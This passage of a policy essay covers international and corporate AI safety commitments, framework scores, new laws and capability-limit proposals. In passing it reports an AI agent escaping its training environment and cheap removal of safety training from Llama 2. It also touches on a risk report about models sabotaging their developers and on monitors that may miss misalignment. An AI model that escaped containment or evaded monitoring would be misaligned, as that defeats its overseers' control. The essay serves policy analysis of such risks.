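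Five texts are a weak test, and other things changed between them. The United States changed government three weeks before the Paris summit, and France and India wanted to talk about access, jobs and energy as well as safety. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, called the Paris declaration "a welcome shift" away from AI safety. So passages may be missing as much because the hosts wanted to discuss other things as because reluctant governments refused to accept them.

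### Safety institutes and a scientific report

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group agreed on something more practical, the importance of working together on testing. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western AI developers in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and a statement of intent to build an international network for AI safety science. This resembles the side agreement in the five-state example, where willing countries did more without undoing the broader text.

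Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had their own by the end of 2024. The summits were only partly responsible for the institutes, since Britain's grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI set up months before Bletchley. They played a larger part in creating the network that links the institutes. Leaders at the Seoul summit stated the plan for it, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

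The British and American institutes have survived a change in political priorities, but under new names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can block the release of a model, and both have depended on companies to give them access. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements by the end of 2024 giving the American institute direct access to their models.

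The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies.

The Seoul ministers had set the same deadline for the full report and for their proposals on thresholds. The scientists delivered the report before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. The report required a chair, a staff and willing experts, whereas the thresholds required governments to agree on when a model from one of their own companies would be too dangerous.

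### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, setting out which dangers each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises, several of which allow exceptions.

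| | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks, including before release | During training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Each company sets its own |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| IV | Do not develop or deploy a model if nothing keeps its risks below them | The company judges the risk |
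| V | Keep improving its methods | None |
| VI | Follow promises I to V and assign people and money to them | None |
| VII | Tell the public how it is doing this | Not if it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part | "if at all" |

The fourth promise is much more demanding than anything in the UN resolutions, because a company that keeps it might have to abandon a product worth billions.

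METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework, so 60 percent of the 20 signatories clearly did what they had promised. METR is an American organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. According to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories have published nothing of the kind: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). The other two are harder to classify, because IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices.

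### What the frameworks contain

A company can keep the promise to publish a safety framework even if the document contains very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French organisation, examined what the twelve documents commit each company to do. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Other members of the team then checked the scores for consistency.

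| Company | First framework | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 33% |
| G42 | After | 24% |
| Meta | After | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 20% |
| Microsoft | After | 18% |
| Amazon | After | 18% |
| xAI | After | 16% |
| NVIDIA | After | 16% |
| Magic | After | 11% |
| Naver | After | 10% |
| Cohere | After | 8% |

The median score is 18 percent. The nuclear industry developed its practices over decades and after several accidents, so a low score against that standard is unsurprising. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies have already written. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would score 54 percent. The ranking is also open to some disagreement. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

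The frameworks are weakest on the firmest commitments in the Seoul text, which concern risk thresholds and halting development. Every company scores below 25 percent on stating its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, although under the Seoul text it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. Most companies also use discretionary language about pausing. Stelling and colleagues quote phrases such as "may consider", whereas the Seoul commitment was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

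Some companies have since weakened their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, unlike the second, lets the company justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to give public reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic did give reasons in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not. It therefore followed the Seoul text more closely than the other two companies, though the commitment it dropped was the most important of the three.

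Companies made new pledges in New Delhi that month, including one to share evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). That evidence may be useful, but sharing it would never require a company to hold back a model.

### Did companies keep an earlier set of promises?

The most detailed study of compliance concerns earlier promises that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects including testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated images. Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

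On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

The watermarking commitment raises the average because companies that make no images or audio passed those questions automatically. Without it, the average falls to 47 percent. One of the lowest scores was for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model. The paper gives two averages for this, 17 and 23 percent, depending on whether Palantir gets zero or full marks.

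A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The study counts only public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. But the White House did not set up any other way to check, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a low score acted without publishing evidence or did nothing.

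### Publishing a risk report and showing that risk is low

Anthropic has gone further than most signatories in publishing its reasoning. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether its models might act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The report put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed it from outside the company. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a later report, on the risk of AI automating AI research, and then wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026).

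Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 would do very well on a checklist drawn from the Seoul commitments, since it assesses severe risks, explains the safeguards and gives outsiders a role. METR published its assessment on 20 October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But METR reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

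That reason will get weaker as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could say this because Anthropic invited it in. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored commits a company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

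### What the companies would have done anyway

Sceptics can point out that the leading companies already had the frameworks they promised to publish at Seoul. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit. The promise to publish therefore had no effect on these three. In the White House study, the first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were also closer to what they pledged.

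The other nine frameworks are stronger evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Naver and Magic published theirs within a few months of Seoul. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the deadline, though xAI's was a draft. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same week by chance, so the Seoul deadline very probably explains the timing. It may also be why several companies wrote a framework at all, although the EU was then drafting rules that would also call for such documents, so some of the six might have written one later anyway.

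But these nine documents commit their companies to less than the earlier frameworks do. They average 16 percent on SaferAI's scale, compared with 29 percent for the three companies that already had a framework. Practice may explain part of the gap, since those three had revised their frameworks by the time SaferAI scored them.

There is less evidence that the Seoul summit changed how companies build or release models. The best-known case of a framework affecting a release came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic had committed to such safeguards eight months before the summit. Crediting the summit would require a similar decision by a company that wrote its first framework because of the pledge. Internal records at Microsoft or Amazon might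 include one, but neither company has published such records.

### From promises to statutes

Legislators have since made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. In Europe, the AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, who can sign a code of practice to show that they comply.

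| Duty | In the Seoul text? | Where the law now requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | California; New York from 2027 |
| Give a regulator a framework that meets set criteria | Only sharing details with governments "as appropriate" | EU, for companies that sign the code |
| Follow its own framework | Yes, with no penalty | California, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
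| Report serious incidents by a deadline | No | California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | California |
| Undergo an independent audit every year | No | Illinois from 2028 |

The first three rows are hardening in the sense used here, and the last three go beyond what companies promised in Seoul. The idea predates the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months earlier, a California senator introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it, and the same senator then wrote SB 53. In that bill's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported well enough. Seoul probably helped by spreading the practice, which made it harder for companies to call the requirement unworkable.

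Companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not always support rules with legal force. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Making commitments legally binding can also lead parties to promise less, as Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff found with environmental agreements. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so each definite commitment in it exposes the company to a possible fine. If a company says only that it "may" pause, a violation is hard to prove, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as one. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its existing policy. SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

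The Illinois audits could give outsiders the access that METR had only by invitation, but what outsiders learn will depend heavily on what the auditors examine. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic already promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working within that limit could confirm that Anthropic had written its risk report on time and sent it to the right people without checking whether the company's monitoring works.

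## Whether AI safety commitments need every state

State and European laws bind companies that do business in those markets, and a voluntary pledge covers only the companies that sign it. A developer that operates outside those markets and has not signed a pledge can ignore both. How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from the least careful developer anywhere in the world or from a few companies and governments at the frontier.

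### The case for covering everyone

Some writers see AI as a weakest-link problem, like the virus laboratories in the five-state example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that some future invention might let almost anyone cause mass destruction, and asked what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs from common materials. If such an invention appeared, every country would have to control its own citizens, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reach the same conclusion for a different reason. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so it hardly matters who builds it.

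Open-weight models are the best practical evidence for this side. Their developers publish the model files, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once a comparable open model is available without them.

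AI misuse may already be spreading. British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that officials had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Some of that rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### The case for starting with a few

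Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can use computing power to control advanced AI. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, though the data covered only a fraction of the world's chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which have committed to spend $895 billion and $750 billion on computing, respectively.

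Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in 2023 why this concentration matters even though capabilities spread. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level, but it also takes the richest ones further, so they should usually discover a dangerous ability first. Everyone else then has some time to prepare. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model after

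8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months,

and one with a hundredth could do so after about 53 months. Better chips shorten the wait, and publication or theft of the leader's model ends it immediately.

The two arguments partly concern different dangers. If a model can help people build weapons or break into computers, the risk eventually depends on everyone who has a copy, so restraint at the frontier only delays it. At first, only frontier developers can lose control of a system more capable than any before it. The least careful developer still matters there, but only a handful of developers are at the frontier. A pause among them also has a time limit. If the best outsider is three months behind, it will catch up about three months into the pause, and the developers who paused will then have to bring it into the agreement or resume work.

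Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain. Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. The rest mainly want affordable access, protection from attacks and some say in the rules. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact against the misuse of AI, but also for technology based on "open source" rather than "exclusive models", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. India builds its own models, but a country behind the frontier gains a lot from free models today and bears only part of the later risk.

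An agreement on computing power needs to include the countries that host data centres, even those with small AI industries, because customers could easily evade it by renting chips in a country outside it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

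### How AI compares with the earlier technologies

| Technology | Who could cause serious harm | What outsiders could see | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit, 1963 | Two states | Launches, but not always what they carried | Governments |
| Biological weapons, 1986 | Many states, and possibly small groups | Very little | Governments, universities and companies |
| Large driftnets, 1989 | More than 1,000 boats, mostly from three fleets | The nets | Companies under government licence |
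| Space debris, 2007 | Any satellite operator | All but the smaller pieces | Governments, and increasingly companies |
| State hacking, 2015 | Many governments | The damage and often the culprit | Mainly governments |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few developers at first, many more later | Large data centres, but not what runs in them | Mainly companies |

The space treaty is a more useful precedent for AI than for most technologies because there are few frontier developers, so an agreement between two states could again cover most of the danger. As capabilities spread, this similarity will fade and biological weapons will become the closer comparison, because a small laboratory can be as dangerous as a large one.

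AI development is harder to check than satellites but easier to check than work on germs. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite photographs, but an outsider cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Debris tracking and driftnet patrols are therefore poor guides to checking AI commitments. The biological returns are a better guide, but a discouraging one, because a developer's account of its own safeguards has the same weakness as a government's account of its own laboratories. Counting chips could help verify how much computing power a developer has, but not how careful it is.

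Most of the precedents are weaker guides for AI because it develops so quickly. The space declaration and the first driftnet resolution each took about three years to produce their main result, and the norms of 2015 came 11 years after the first UN expert group on hacking. Anthropic has disclosed data on three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would have about eight more within a year.

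Fixed technical limits can go out of date just as quickly. The same article cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so some of the models it was meant to cover may fall below the threshold, although the law also counts later fine-tuning. Precedents that gave somebody a continuing task are less prone to this problem. The Secretary-General's investigators had procedures and laboratories ready decades before the attack in Syria, and regulators shortened the 25-year debris limit to five years without renegotiating the UN text.

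Because private companies control AI, satellite licensing is the most relevant model. A regulator can refuse a licence to a company with a poor safety plan. The cyber norms are less useful because they mainly address hacking by governments. The driftnet case is also somewhat less useful, because the United States threatened foreign fleets with almost no harm to itself, whereas most of the leading AI companies are American.

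### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
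- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails require much more of companies than of governments, and they do not provide for any check on governments. Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the developers' offices. That would be a real advance on the Seoul commitments, which only required companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part. The committee member Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would accept it, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people at the companies were worried and had told him that someone needed to intervene.

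The G20 decides by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and India. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit of Pacific economies, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports, which may have made Britain's hopes look weaker. The G20 can issue a declaration without the United States, as it did in Johannesburg in 2025 when the United States stayed away, but such a declaration on frontier AI would not cover most of the companies developing it. Members have already agreed on one AI text under the American presidency, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

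India may object to the fourth guardrail. Burnham explained it as concentrating models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with Modi's preference for open source. Underdal's law would predict a text that mentions both aims without a decision on open weights.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December 2026, and leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain could write the guardrails into its own law in the meantime, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation. This gives any reluctant G20 member some influence over British law.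 It is a poor way to use a consensus forum, because negotiating a broad text would delay a stricter British law that needs no other country's consent.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits on capability. Developers would not pass the first limit until they could monitor their models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

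According to Constantin, in September an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company paused work on its strongest models. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The usual argument for an agreement is that a company loses less by holding back if its rivals do the same. A limit that covered only American companies would not solve the problem for long. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also need a government's permission under antitrust law.

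Pachocki's proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For a test text of N word fragments,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual fragment),

perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If those losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Perplexity is the number of equally likely text fragments that would make the next fragment as hard to predict.

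Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks. One is that loss does not measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains.

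The second drawback is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

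Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the published figures are not comparable. An outside body could fix that problem by testing every company's model on the same secret text, but this would not fix the second drawback. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks. Kaplan and Burnham both support embedded evaluators, so this part of the current proposals has the best prospects. It would also be the most useful, since someone who can see the training records might notice when a company games the measure.

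### Agreements between the United States and China

The US and China have made progress with each other on AI despite Trump's rejection of global rules. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that at their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

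Neither the US nor China has made public who will staff their AI incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The closest precedent is the UN's directory of cyber contacts, which does little about deliberate attacks. The AI channel may be more useful because both governments would want to stop an escaped or malfunctioning model.

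Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain, since Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer statement in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also opposed a mandate in Geneva to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same month as the Shenzhen agreement, so it seems to prefer making a promise to one rival over negotiating a treaty with all states.

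Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track chips and verify how they were used. Scher and his colleagues say that the political will does not exist and that new training methods could undermine the limits. McCandlish's figures support the worry about training methods.

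The space treaty worked partly because neither power knew who would reach the Moon first. Bessent, by contrast, considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. A government that expects to win has less reason to accept limits. Chip controls also make verification harder, because China would have to show inspectors chips that the United States has tried to keep from it.

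### A broad declaration with a stricter agreement beside it

Some proposals would involve all states but let a few commit to more. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI that would set general aims and let governments add protocols on particular subjects. The few states with frontier AI developers could then accept strict duties without waiting for the rest.

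Governments began protecting the ozone layer before every state had agreed to specific cuts. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained general promises, and two dozen countries then signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set deadlines and amounts for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and later a fund to pay for the change, and eventually every state joined. A few companies make most frontier AI models, just as a few made most of those chemicals, but the chemical companies could sell substitutes, and nobody has a safer substitute for a frontier model.

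Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body certify countries' regulation of civilian AI. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits with other states, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Both schemes include enforcement, which the UN's AI resolutions lack. They check whether a country has a competent regulator, which is easier than checking every model. However, both depend on the United States regulating its own companies first.

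### Whether small groups can speak for the rest

Critics object that such groups make rules for people who had no part in writing them. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. Excluded governments may also turn to a rival group. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai and warned against letting AI be reserved for a few countries and companies.

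The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that a small group can spread its rules. It began with 16 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its recommendations, although they are not binding. Many did so because banks avoid the countries that the task force lists, so their commitment doesn't show that they consider the rules fair.

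The objection is weaker when a group restricts only itself. If the United States and China stopped their own companies from training a dangerous model, other countries would be safer and would give up little except earlier access to it. The objection is much stronger when the group withholds chips or models from others, because those countries then bear the burden of safety rules they did not choose. The ozone agreement addressed that complaint with money and extra time. A group on AI would probably have to offer cheap access to tested models, which would have to compete with open-weight models that anyone can already download for free.
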